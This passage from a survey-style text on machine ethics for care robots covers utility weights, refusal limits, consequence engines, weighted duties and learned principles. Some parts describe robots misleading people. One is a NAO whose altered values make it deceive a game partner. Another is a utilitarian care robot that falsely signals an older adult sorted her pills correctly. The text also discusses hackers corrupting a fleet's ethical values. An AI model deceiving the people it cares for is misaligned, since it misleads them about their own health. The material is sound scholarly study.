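Suppose a person with diabetes asks a home robot for a slice of cake. The numbers and rules below are invented for illustration and are not those of the 2017 agent, though they follow the same outline of scoring each response under each law. None of the responses endangers the robot, so the third law adds nothing and the total for a response *a* is:

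U(a) = w · H(a) + O(a)

*H* is the score for avoiding harm, *O* is the score for obedience, and *w* is the weight that the designer gives to harm. In plain words, the Soar rules are:

1. If someone asks for a dessert, propose three operators: bring it, offer fruit instead, and refuse.
2. If the person asking has diabetes, give "bring it" −6 for harm and "offer fruit" −1, because fruit also contains sugar. Multiply both by the harm weight.
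3. Give "bring it" 10 for obedience, "offer fruit" 4 and "refuse" −10.
4. Once Soar has selected an operator, fetch the cake, suggest the fruit, or decline and say why.

Soar adds up the numbers for each operator and, under a greedy policy, selects the one with the highest total. The designer starts with a harm weight of 2 and changes only that weight.

| Response | Harm | Obedience | Total, *w* = 2 | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 15 |
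|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cake | −6 | 10 | −2 | **4** | −80 |
| Offer fruit | −1 | 4 | **2** | 3 | −11 |
| Refuse | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−10** |

The robot offers fruit when the weight is 2. It brings the cake when the weight is 1, although its estimate of the harm has not changed. It refuses outright when the weight is 15.

We can find the weights at which the choice changes by setting two totals equal. Bringing the cake and offering fruit tie when −6*w* + 10 = −*w* + 4, which gives *w* = 1.2. Offering fruit and refusing tie when −*w* + 4 = −10, which gives *w* = 14. The robot therefore brings the cake below 1.2, offers fruit between 1.2 and 14, and refuses above 14. A designer who chose 2 could not tell from that number alone that it is close to the first boundary and far from the second.

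Under Asimov's strict order, the robot would refuse here, since refusing is the only response with no harm. That seems too severe for a bowl of fruit. The designer's choice of what counts as harm can matter more than the weight given to it. If the distress of being refused also counts as a harm, scored −2, offering fruit becomes the least harmful response. The robot would then offer fruit under the strict order, and it would no longer refuse at any positive weight.

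The robot's choice depends just as much on the health data. For a family member without diabetes, rule 2 doesn't fire, the totals are 10, 4 and −10, and the robot brings the cake. It does the same for someone whose diabetes is missing from the record, because these rules treat a blank entry as good health. A cautious designer would add a rule that makes the robot ask about health when the record is empty.

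Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, built a simulated care robot with a similar adjustment. An elderly resident acknowledges a reminder to take her medicine but doesn't take it. The robot can report this to a care worker, log it, or remind her again, and it scores each option separately for her wellbeing and her autonomy. The designers set how strongly the robot favours each value. A higher setting lowers the score an option needs before the robot may break a rule, such as obeying the resident.

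Their settings act as thresholds. The robot breaks a rule only if the option also has support from stored cases, which an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience had judged, so a badly chosen setting is not enough to make it break one. The cake robot has no such second check, and its harm weight goes directly into a sum.

Choosing a weight does not settle whether the robot should make this decision for an adult at all. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023) lists a robot that takes high-calorie food away from an older person among its ethically unclear cases.

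### Dori, a robot that users can refuse

Kim's group later built Dori, a care robot for frail older people who live at home. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that looks like a teddy bear and has a camera, a touch screen and a medicine dispenser. Its software connects Soar to a chatbot engine, a database and cloud services. Unlike the 2017 experiment, in which the robot refused the person, Dori required the researchers to decide what a robot should do when the person refuses it.

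The researchers presented two dilemmas to 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff, who answered on seven-point scales. In the first, Mr. A has nearly fallen twice. He lets the robot watch him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. Participants rated whether the robot should stop filming as soon as an older person tells it to, with 7 meaning "immediately". The care workers averaged 3.82 and the medical staff 5.28, a statistically significant difference.

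In the second dilemma, Mr. K ignores the robot's reminders to take his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy. Neither group wanted the robot to give up at the first refusal (averages of 3.09 and 3.20). Both leaned slightly towards stopping after about three attempts (4.82 and 4.80).

Kim and colleagues adopted the care workers' judgements because Dori takes over part of their job. If a user won't take her medicine, Dori prompts her three times, then stops and sends a record to her family and medical staff. If she tells it to turn off the camera, it explains why it is watching and asks again, then stops filming if she still refuses. During a task that assists the caregiver, it may ask up to three times. To address Mr. A's dilemma, the team also designed Dori so that it can track a person's joint positions without storing images.

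Like the earlier work, Dori combines Soar and ROS and addresses health and refusal, but it does not use utilitarian scoring. Kim and colleagues describe a fixed limit of three prompts, whereas the food agent would have compared totals. Users can understand and predict such a limit more easily than a weighted sum, but the limit as described is the same for a missed vitamin and a missed heart drug. A score could distinguish the two if somebody supplied the right numbers.

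The choice of respondents is harder to defend, because the survey was answered by caregivers rather than the older people who will live with Dori. Kim and colleagues assumed that older people would have the same goals as their families. Mr. K, who would rather stay awake than take his medicine, is a plausible counterexample. The two professional groups also disagreed about filming, so choosing the care workers' answer meant accepting less privacy in the bathroom. The team had yet to run a long-term trial in older people's homes when it published.

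### Soar as a judge of walking speed

After the food agent, Dang worked with different colleagues on a robot that follows a person. In *A Cognitive Robotic System for a Human-Following Robot*, Dang, Ahn and colleagues combined Soar with an obstacle-avoidance method so that the robot could reach the person without collisions. Essabri (2025) continued this line of work in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Navigation Using Soar*. He objected that Soar had been choosing individual turns, which made the movement less smooth. In his version, separate navigation software plans the route and drives the robot, and Soar sets only the distance to keep and the maximum speed.

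The robot has two speed limits. Essabri took 0.4 metres per second from earlier research as a speed that people find comfortable in a robot, and 1 metre per second as the limit for situations where comfort matters less. Nine operators cover situations such as queues, corridors and intersections. One rule proposes the higher limit if the person is more than four metres ahead in an open area. Another proposes the lower limit if there are more than two people within five metres. When both apply, a hand-written preference ranks the lower limit as better.

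Essabri tested the system in a simulated office against two robots with fixed speed limits. The results for the whole route are averages of three runs.

| System | Average distance from the person | Time taken | Time over the limit when it should have been slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.4 m/s | 8.8 m | 346 s | 0% |
| Fixed limit of 1 m/s | 3.6 m | 265 s | 64% |
| Soar | 3.4 m | 272 s | 4% |

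The Soar robot kept up with the person almost as well as the fast robot and seldom broke the lower limit. However, the comparison appears to use Soar's own rules to decide when the robot should have been slow. If so, the 4% measures how well the robot followed those rules, and no real people took part to say whether they felt comfortable. The conditions were also easy, because the simulator gave the robot everyone's exact position and the person it followed walked at a steady 0.3 metres per second, far slower than most people walk. The robot's speed changed abruptly whenever Soar switched limits, and Essabri notes that people may find this unpredictable.

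The thesis keeps the idea that a robot should adjust its behaviour to the people around it, but leaves out refusal, health and utility scores. Essabri used "better" and "worse" preferences instead of numbers, and so did not have to quantify the trade-off between falling behind and making bystanders uncomfortable. In a crowd, the robot slows down no matter how far behind it falls.

Essabri had to compare the operators two at a time. Nine operators make 36 pairs, but 29 of these can never compete. For instance, a robot can't be both near to and far from the same person. The other seven pairs all involve crowds. Essabri ranked the operators in three of them and marked those in the other four as indifferent. A tenth operator would add nine more pairs to check, and Essabri lists this growing work as a limitation of his approach.

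## Predicting consequences and calculating welfare

Essabri ranked the robot's actions by hand, and the food agent's designers gave each response a number, so both methods relied on people to rate actions in advance. A robot can instead predict the results of each action and compute a score from them. The designer assigns values to outcomes, such as a fall or a late meal, and the robot can use those values to score actions that nobody has rated.

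### Expected utility

An action can usually turn out in more than one way, so the robot has to combine the value of each outcome with its probability. The standard formula is:

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, given what it has observed so far. U(*o*) is the outcome's numerical value. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1. EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

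For a utilitarian robot, U(*o*) is the total welfare of everyone the outcome affects. The formula works with any other values too, including bad ones, and it doesn't specify how to share welfare between people.

### A noise in the next room

Suppose a robot is taking medicine to a resident when it hears a thud that may be someone falling. In this invented example, delivering the medicine on time is worth 5 and delivering it late is worth 3. An injury that nobody attends to costs 100. If the robot stops to check, the medicine will be late, but anyone who is hurt will get help. We can assume for now that an injury costs nothing if help comes quickly. If *p* is the chance that someone is injured, then:

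- EU(continue) = 5 − 100*p*
- EU(check) = 3

Checking is better when 100*p* is greater than 2, that is, when the chance of injury exceeds 2%. If the designer sets the penalty for an unattended injury at 20 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 10%.

| Chance of injury | Check | Continue, injury costs 100 | Continue, injury costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 15% | 3 | −10 | 2 |

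Two robots with the same microphones and the same 5% estimate would act differently because their designers disagreed about how bad an injury is.

Prompt help doesn't undo an injury. If an injury still lowers the score by 40 when someone attends to it, checking scores 3 − 40*p* and the first threshold rises from 2% to 3.3%, because only the harm that checking would prevent counts in its favour.

The robot could also call out "Are you all right?" and go to check only if nobody says yes. Suppose that asking lowers the score by 0.1, that an uninjured person always says yes and that an injured one never does. Asking then scores 4.9 − 2*p*. With injuries at 100, asking beats carrying on once the chance of injury passes 0.1%, and with injuries at 20, once it passes about 0.6%. The two designers now disagree only about very unlikely injuries. An easy way of finding out more can matter more than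 settling on the right value, although asking would fail with a resident who says she is fine when she isn't.

### The Utilibot

The example took the probability of an injury as given. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a home robot that would work out such probabilities itself and choose the action with the highest expected utility for human health. The robot's decision software has four modules.

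| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| User Network | Vital signs from a wearable monitor, a medical questionnaire, symptoms | Probabilities of conditions such as a stroke, now and at the next moment |
| Environment Network | Sensor readings, data on poisons and household hazards | Probabilities of accidents, and a map of where they are likely |
| Decision Network | The results of both networks, plus the actions available for the current task | The likely results of each action, with their values |
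| Planner | The Decision Network's model | A policy, which gives the best action for every situation the robot may meet |

The first two modules are Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects and give each link a probability, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor. Cloos would take the initial probabilities from experts and medical statistics and adjust them to the user. When new readings arrive, the network recalculates the other probabilities. Sudden numbness, together with high blood pressure and a changed heart trace, would raise the estimated probability of a stroke. The Decision Network also includes actions and values.

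The planner is there because a choice can do its harm several steps later. If the robot sprays cleaner over a bowl of fruit, nobody suffers until someone eats the fruit. Cloos therefore models the problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities and each state carries an immediate reward. In the usual form, the long-term value of a state *s* is:

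U(s) = R(s) + γ · max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · U(s′)

R(*s*) is the immediate reward, and T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Because the value of each state includes the value of the states that follow, the later poisoning lowers the score of spraying near the fruit.

Cloos values health on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F scores −1000, and one of 104°F might score −800. Cloos argues that the scale isn't arbitrary because the best and worst readings are facts about human bodies. Those facts may determine the ends of the scale, but not the values between them. A treatment with an 89% chance of killing the patient and an 11% chance of restoring perfect health has an expected utility of −890 + 110 = −780, so a robot that maximized expected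 utility on this scale would choose it over leaving the patient with a fever of 104°F.

The predictions also depend on accurate medical knowledge. Cloos lists giving aspirin to someone having a stroke among the robot's "non-threatening actions". Some strokes are caused by bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse, so doctors normally want a scan first. A robot with the wrong probabilities for aspirin could harm the patient even if it made no error in its calculations.

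Cloos sketched this design but did not build the robot. The first version would look after one person in a sensor-filled laboratory while mopping the floor, making tea and cleaning the kitchen counter. Later versions would also consider pleasure and pain, and then a second person. The sketch is still useful as a list of the many things a robot needs to know to calculate welfare, even when it does only three chores.

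### Simulating actions before taking them

Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a much smaller system and got it to work on real robots. The robots had a simulator to predict where everyone would end up, but no medical model. They used the simulator much as a Soar agent can try out an operator on a copy of the situation.

The group began with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield describes a test in which a second robot, standing in for a person, headed for a hole it couldn't detect. The ethical robot left its route and cut the other robot off, which made it swerve away from the hole. This worked every time. The group then added a second "person" in danger. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save one, but it sometimes set off towards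 the first, detected the second and kept changing direction until it was too late to save either.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) score the outcomes in this scenario as 0 if a person stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot picks the action with the lowest score for the person, so it will bump into her to keep her from falling. The simulator predicts a single outcome for each action, and the robot treats that prediction as certain. If it weighted the scores by probability, it would collide with her only when the chance of a fall was above 40%, because 0.4 × 10 = 4.

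Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the approach to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. The theory in the title holds that people think about an action using the same mental processes with which they perform it. Vanderelst and Winfield put an "ethical layer" on top of the robot's ordinary controller. About once a second, the software goes through four steps:

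1. **Generate options.** The controller lists places the robot could go. These are two marked locations, A and B, and three points along the other robot's predicted path. It drops any point that the robot can't reach first.
2. **Simulate each option.** The layer extends both robots' paths in straight lines and assumes that they will stop if they come within half a metre of each other.
3. **Evaluate the result.** The layer turns the predicted positions into one number for each option.
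4. **Intervene.** If another option is clearly better than the present one, the layer changes the robot's target. It requires a lead of 0.2, so that noise in the measurements doesn't keep changing the robot's course.

The evaluation starts with safety. For either robot, if *d* is its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous place, its safety is:

I(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.92 half a metre away and almost 1 beyond that. Let *H* be the safety of the "human", *R* the safety of the ethical robot, and *O* its obedience, which is 1 if it follows an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. The desirability *D* of an option is:

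- D = R + 0.75 · O, if H is greater than 0.75
- D = H, otherwise

Vanderelst and Winfield meant the scoring function to reproduce Asimov's three laws, which they chose as a convenient test case. The human counts as safe if she will end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. In that case, the robot considers its orders and its own safety. Otherwise, the score depends only on how close she will get to the danger.

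Four experiments took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with a second NAO robot playing the human. The code stayed the same throughout, and only the robots' goals, the orders and the dangerous location changed.

| Experiment | Set-up | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot's goal is B, which is dangerous. The "human" stands still and gives no order. | Went to A, the safe location |
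| 2. Obedience | The same, but the "human" orders the robot to go to B. | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | The "human" walks towards A, which is dangerous. The robot's goal is B. | Stopped the "human", then went to B |
| 4. Human safety against an order | The same, but the "human" orders the robot to go to B. | Stopped the "human" first, then obeyed |

We can check the second result by hand. Obeying scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 and staying safe scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the robot would walk into danger to follow any order, however pointless.

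But the function doesn't always put human safety first. Suppose the robot can save the person only by disobeying an order and standing 30 centimetres from the danger. Its own safety there is 0.62, so the rescue scores 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13. Letting the person walk into the danger scores higher, at 0.08. This case didn't arise in the experiments, where the robot could stop the "human" further away, but it shows how hard it is to express a strict order of priorities in one number.

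The group later stopped combining predicted consequences into a single score, because people found the score hard to understand and it made formal verification difficult. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that still predicts the consequences of its options but compares them first by the human's distance from danger. It considers its orders only if the options tie on that point, and its own safety only if they are still tied.

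### When the prediction is wrong

The NAO experiments made prediction easy. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the researchers told the ethical robot which location was dangerous. The robot playing the human walked in a straight line at 3 centimetres per second, while the ethical robot could move at 8. Real people usually walk more than thirty times faster than the robot that played the human, and they sometimes turn around unexpectedly.

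Bremner and colleagues allowed for some error. A robot counted as being in danger within 1 metre of the hazard, but the software treated anything under 1.5 metres as too close. When the human was far from the hazard, the robot preferred a meeting point it would reach well before her, in case she moved faster than predicted. When she was close to the hazard, the robot preferred the shortest walk, because a NAO may fall over while walking.

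A better model of the person would also help. The caregiving robot in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (2024) starts from the objects a person might be heading for. It turns each possible intention into an action and simulates what would follow. The robot should cope better with someone who changes direction to pick up a cup, provided it has seen the cup.

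Another remedy is to simulate each option many times with random variations. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) proposes this for assessing assistive technology at the design stage, where many runs from the same starting point show how often each result occurs. If a simulated resident reaches the wet floor in 30 runs out of 100, the robot can use an estimated probability of 30% in the expected utility formula. The estimate still depends on the simulator's accuracy, and more runs won't correct a false assumption about how residents walk.

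When an event is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one thud in a hundred in the medicine robot's building comes from an injury, and that the robot's sound detector flags 90% of these thuds and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 thuds, it will flag 9 of the 10 caused by injuries and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged thud comes from an injury is 9 in 108, or about 8%. At that probability, the robot should check if an injury is weighted at 100 but carry on if it is weighted at 20. A designer who mistook the detector's 90% for the chance of an injury would send the robot to check in both cases.

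A needless check loses 2 points, but ignoring a real injury, weighted at 100, loses 98. If the designer doesn't trust the probabilities, it makes sense to have the robot err on the side of checking, at least until delaying the medicine becomes harmful.

### How far ahead to look

According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the e-puck's simulator could test about 30 actions every half second and follow each for about 70 centimetres of movement. That is enough to help a robot avoid a hole, but not to help it decide whether a late dose tonight will matter tomorrow.

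The computation needed grows quickly as a robot looks further ahead. With 30 options at each step, there are 24.3 million sequences of five steps. At the e-puck's rate of 60 simulations a second, testing them all would take more than four and a half days. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further ahead in the same time. Running each simulation 100 times to estimate probabilities multiplies the computation by 100.

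Cloos's planner avoids listing every sequence by calculating a value for each state and reusing it. But the number of states also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a resident and her home give more than a million combinations, so Cloos suggests grouping outcomes by shared features. The planner's choices also depend on γ, which sets how much less later outcomes count. If γ is 0.9, a harm twenty steps away counts for only 12% of its full value. Discounting this heavily seems wrong when the harm is a poisoning, though it may be reasonable when choosing a chess move.

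Designers can also shorten the list of options. Vanderelst and Winfield considered no more than five, and cited evidence that people seldom weigh more than two or three. Bremner and colleagues added a planner that suggests three further options only when the existing ones would leave the human in danger. A short list keeps the robot quick enough to be useful but may leave out the best action.

Critics of utilitarian machines have argued that no computer could work out all the effects of an action on everyone for all time. Cloos replies that utilitarianism is a standard for what makes an action right and doesn't require anyone to calculate the effects exactly before acting. This is a fair answer to the claim that such robots are impossible, but a robot that estimates badly will still often do the wrong thing by its own standard. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues,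 2018) notes that even a perfect moral reasoner with perfect information might reach unacceptable conclusions if the effects were too complex to compute.

Short horizons can also hide harm that builds up. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) observes that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far the robot's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable. The medicine robot could be right to investigate every thud and still deliver late every evening for a month. The running total would show this problem, which judging each choice separately would miss.

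### The same layer, used for harm

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone has most of what it needs to hurt her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a NAO robot that helped a "human" choose the right answer in a guessing game. A small change to how the robot valued outcomes made it compete with her, and another made it mislead her, although its options and predictions stayed the same.

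At that stage Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured building ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. By the time they published the final version (2018), they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They feared that a dishonest manufacturer could build in bad values, that a user or technician could choose bad settings, and above all that hackers could change the values of a whole fleet. They thought encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but did not expect these to stop a determined attacker. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

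Cave and colleagues reply that machines without ethical reasoning are also open to error and corruption, so leaving it out won't solve the problem. Ethical reasoning might even make a machine harder to corrupt. They accept, though, that the reasoning may be especially vulnerable, which would be a strong argument against including it. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), which answers a broader attack on the field, adds that autonomous machines will operate without ethical constraints unless people insist on building them in.

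Whether the benefits of an ethical layer outweigh its security risk probably depends on the robot. An attacker who takes over an ordinary delivery robot has to work out how to do harm with it, but an ethical layer already contains a model of what harms people, which the attacker could use. This risk is serious for a fleet of cars and smaller for a slow robot that carries medicine down a corridor, where an unnoticed fall is more likely than an attack.

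Vanderelst and Winfield also recommend that users and support engineers have no access to a robot's ethical settings. This would prevent some mistakes and mischief, but a resident who wants someone to check on every noise would get a robot with the same ethical settings as one who would rather be left alone.

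## Scores set by designers, experts and users

Vanderelst and Winfield wanted to lock robots' ethical settings, but someone has to choose them first. In most of the robots described so far, the designers chose them and wrote numbers such as 0.75 for obedience or −1000 for death into the program. This is quick, and anyone with access to the code can check the values. But designers seldom have evidence for one number over another. In the cake example, nothing showed that a harm weight of 2 was better than 1, at which the robot would have brought the cake. The person who wanted the cake had no say and probably couldn't find out the weight.

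Some researchers have taken scores from ethicists, surveys or users instead of from designers. Designers still have some influence, because they decide what to ask and how the answers affect the robot's actions.

### Weighted duties

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, started from an order of importance in medical ethics and turned it into weights. Their program considers three duties: respecting a patient's autonomy (her right to decide for herself), avoiding harm and doing good. It scores an action *a* as:

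M(a) = Σ_d w_d · b(a, d)

Here *b*(*a*, *d*) is a score from −1 to 1 for how well action *a* serves duty *d*, and *w_d* is the duty's weight. The weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for avoiding harm and 0.52 for doing good.

Pontier and Hoorn tested the program in simulation on six cases that the ethicists Buchanan and Brock analysed in 1989. In each case, a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The scores below can be calculated from the published weights.

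| Treatment refused | Reason | Accept | Try again | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic | Irrational fear | −0.76 | 0.76 | Try again |
| 2. Life-saving antibiotic | Long-standing religious beliefs | −0.26 | 0.76 | Accept |
| 3. Antibiotic against mild complications | Long-standing religious beliefs | 0.37 | 0.13 | Accept |
| 4. Relief for the symptoms of a virus | False rumours about safety | 0.24 | −0.24 | Accept |
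| 5. Chemotherapy to gain a few months | Denies having cancer | −0.13 | 0.13 | Try again |
| 6. Safe surgery on a facial growth | Resignation, probably from depression | −0.02 | 0.02 | Try again |

The formula gets the second case wrong. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. Accepting the religious refusal then scores 1.74, and the program's decisions match the ethicists' in all six cases.

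Adjusting the weights could not have replaced this rule. The program has weights for autonomy (*A*), avoiding harm (*H*) and doing good (*G*). With the inputs that Pontier and Hoorn used, it gives the right answer about chemotherapy only if *H* + *G* is greater than *A*, and about the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic only if *H* + *G* is less than 0.75*A*. No positive weights can meet both conditions.

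The extra points don't fully protect the patient's decision either. Suppose the worker could also ask the patient's religious adviser to speak to the patient, and that this option scored 0.6 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties. Its total of 1.86 would beat 1.74, so the program would select it even though the rule was supposed to protect the patient's decision. A "prohibit" preference in Soar would avoid this problem.

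Agreement on six cases is weak evidence, especially because one of them prompted the extra rule. Pontier and Hoorn point out that a competent patient's request for euthanasia would get the same inputs as the religious refusal, so the program would have to accept both, even though euthanasia is illegal in many countries. They also question whether a patient under pressure from a religious leader is fully autonomous.

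*Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, describes a later version that models autonomy in more detail. It multiplies a person's freedom from interference by her ability to make a considered choice. That ability is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, for information, mental capacity and reflection. A patient with 0.8 on all three gets only 0.51 for ability. Multiplying makes sense at the extremes, since a person with no information can't make an informed choice, but it can make a fairly capable person look only half autonomous.

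### Learning a principle from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson rejected fixed weights before Pontier and Hoorn had problems with them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. The principle covers what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which are binding unless a more pressing duty overrides them.

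In an example from Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, a person refuses her medicine, and a robot can either notify a supervisor or leave her alone. Notifying satisfies the duty to prevent harm by one degree and violates the duty to respect autonomy by one degree, so it is scored (1, −1). Leaving her alone is scored (−1, 1). The ethicists say notifying is right here, so the program stores the difference between the two actions' scores, (2, −2), as an example of a better choice and the reverse, (−2, 2), as an example of a worse one.

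GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rules out all the worse choices. For this one case, requiring that an action be no more than one degree worse at preventing harm would be enough. If a tighter limit also rules out a choice that the ethicists approved, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

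The principle it learned for medication reminders has three such clauses. If notifying prevents no extra harm, a four-degree gain in benefit justifies a two-degree loss of autonomy, but a two-degree gain does not.

The method also shows when the description of a case is incomplete. If two cases have identical numbers but the ethicists judge them differently, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicists must add a duty or use finer degrees to tell the cases apart. For example, anyone who entered opposite verdicts for the religious refusal and the euthanasia request would have to specify how the two cases differ.

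Anderson and Anderson tested four principles, including one for driving and one for search and rescue, by putting 28 questions to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%).

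Most of the disagreement was about whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again, the choice Pontier and Hoorn had given their program. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not decide matters on which ethicists really disagree. This limit is sensible, but it would rule out some of the decisions a care robot faces most often.

### The eldercare robot

The Andersons put a learned principle into an eldercare robot, starting with a prototype on a NAO. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports a simulated version and a physical one. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes one of the robot's decisions in full.

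The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". It uses a decision tree to rate, from these facts, how far each of six actions satisfies or violates each of seven duties, from −2 ("much" violated) to 2 ("much" satisfied). It then sorts the actions by comparing them in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses, and carries out the top one.

In the example, the robot has a full battery, and the patient has refused medicine after a reminder. The table leaves out two duties, about interaction and immobility, because they score 0 for every action.

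| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Simple total | Rank under the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Notify a supervisor | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 5 |
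| Remind the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 6 |

The robot warns the patient that it will notify a supervisor if the refusal continues. Adding up the duties would have tied this warning with looking for another task and with charging a battery that is already full. The principle breaks the tie because one of its clauses ranks an action higher if it prevents more harm and isn't much worse in certain other respects.

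*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a second decision, in which the robot reminds the patient. Reminding is the only action that keeps a commitment, and every other action breaks one. The simple totals again produce a three-way tie.

The ethicists' consensus shapes the principle, but the decision tree learned the numbers in the table from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. If that ethicist had judged that missing this dose does no harm, the whole "prevent harm" column would be 0, and the robot would follow the same principle but look for another task. One person's view of the facts can therefore change the decision even when everyone agrees on the principle.

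Graded duties let the robot respond to the stakes, unlike Dori's fixed limit of three prompts. The Andersons imagine a care-home robot called ETHEL that reminds a resident to take his medicine. He is busy talking at the first reminder, so ETHEL accepts a delay. When he ignores the second, he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so ETHEL tells a nurse.

### Surveys about deception

A survey brings in more people than a panel of ethicists. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked whether it is acceptable to deceive someone to encourage them. In one scenario, an older adult makes mistakes while practising sorting pills. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and the other player could lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

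The team collected 100 valid responses from lay people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It also invited 30 ethics experts, of whom 22 replied. Lay people gave their own opinions, while experts said what each of five theories would imply: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Only the experts could answer "uncertain".

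Chen and colleagues then tested whether people's answers differed between the pills and the game. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Basis of the answer | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, or five games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lay opinion | 0.055 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
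| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

When the person was doing badly, deception about pills was significantly less acceptable than deception about the game, both to lay people and under four of the five theories. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because mistakes with medicine can be dangerous. That is plausible, but the scenarios also differ in the person's age, so the survey can't separate the effect of risk from a feeling that it is acceptable to humour children but not adults.

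Some of these results depend on very few people. The test gives the value of 0.031 for the ethics of care when only six experts answer the two scenarios differently, all in the same direction. We would also expect an occasional false positive from twelve tests. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve to allow for this, only the results for lay opinion, utilitarianism and the ethics of care in the last column remain significant.

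### From survey answers to a robot's behaviour

Chen, Arkin and colleagues explain in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* how a NAO robot would use the answers about pills. They turn the survey data into six sets of cases, one for each of the five theories and one for lay opinion. Each set has four cases, covering the combinations of acceptable or poor performance with a calm or frustrated person, which makes 24 cases in total. Each case contains the probabilities of deceiving and of telling the truth, derived from the survey.

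Someone first chooses which set of cases the robot will use. During the training, the robot finds the case closest to the present situation and picks an action at random according to that case's probabilities. In the team's example, an older adult has just made a mistake sorting pills, but she is performing acceptably overall and is calm. The robot, using the utilitarian cases, selects deception and makes a happy gesture, as though she had sorted the pills correctly.

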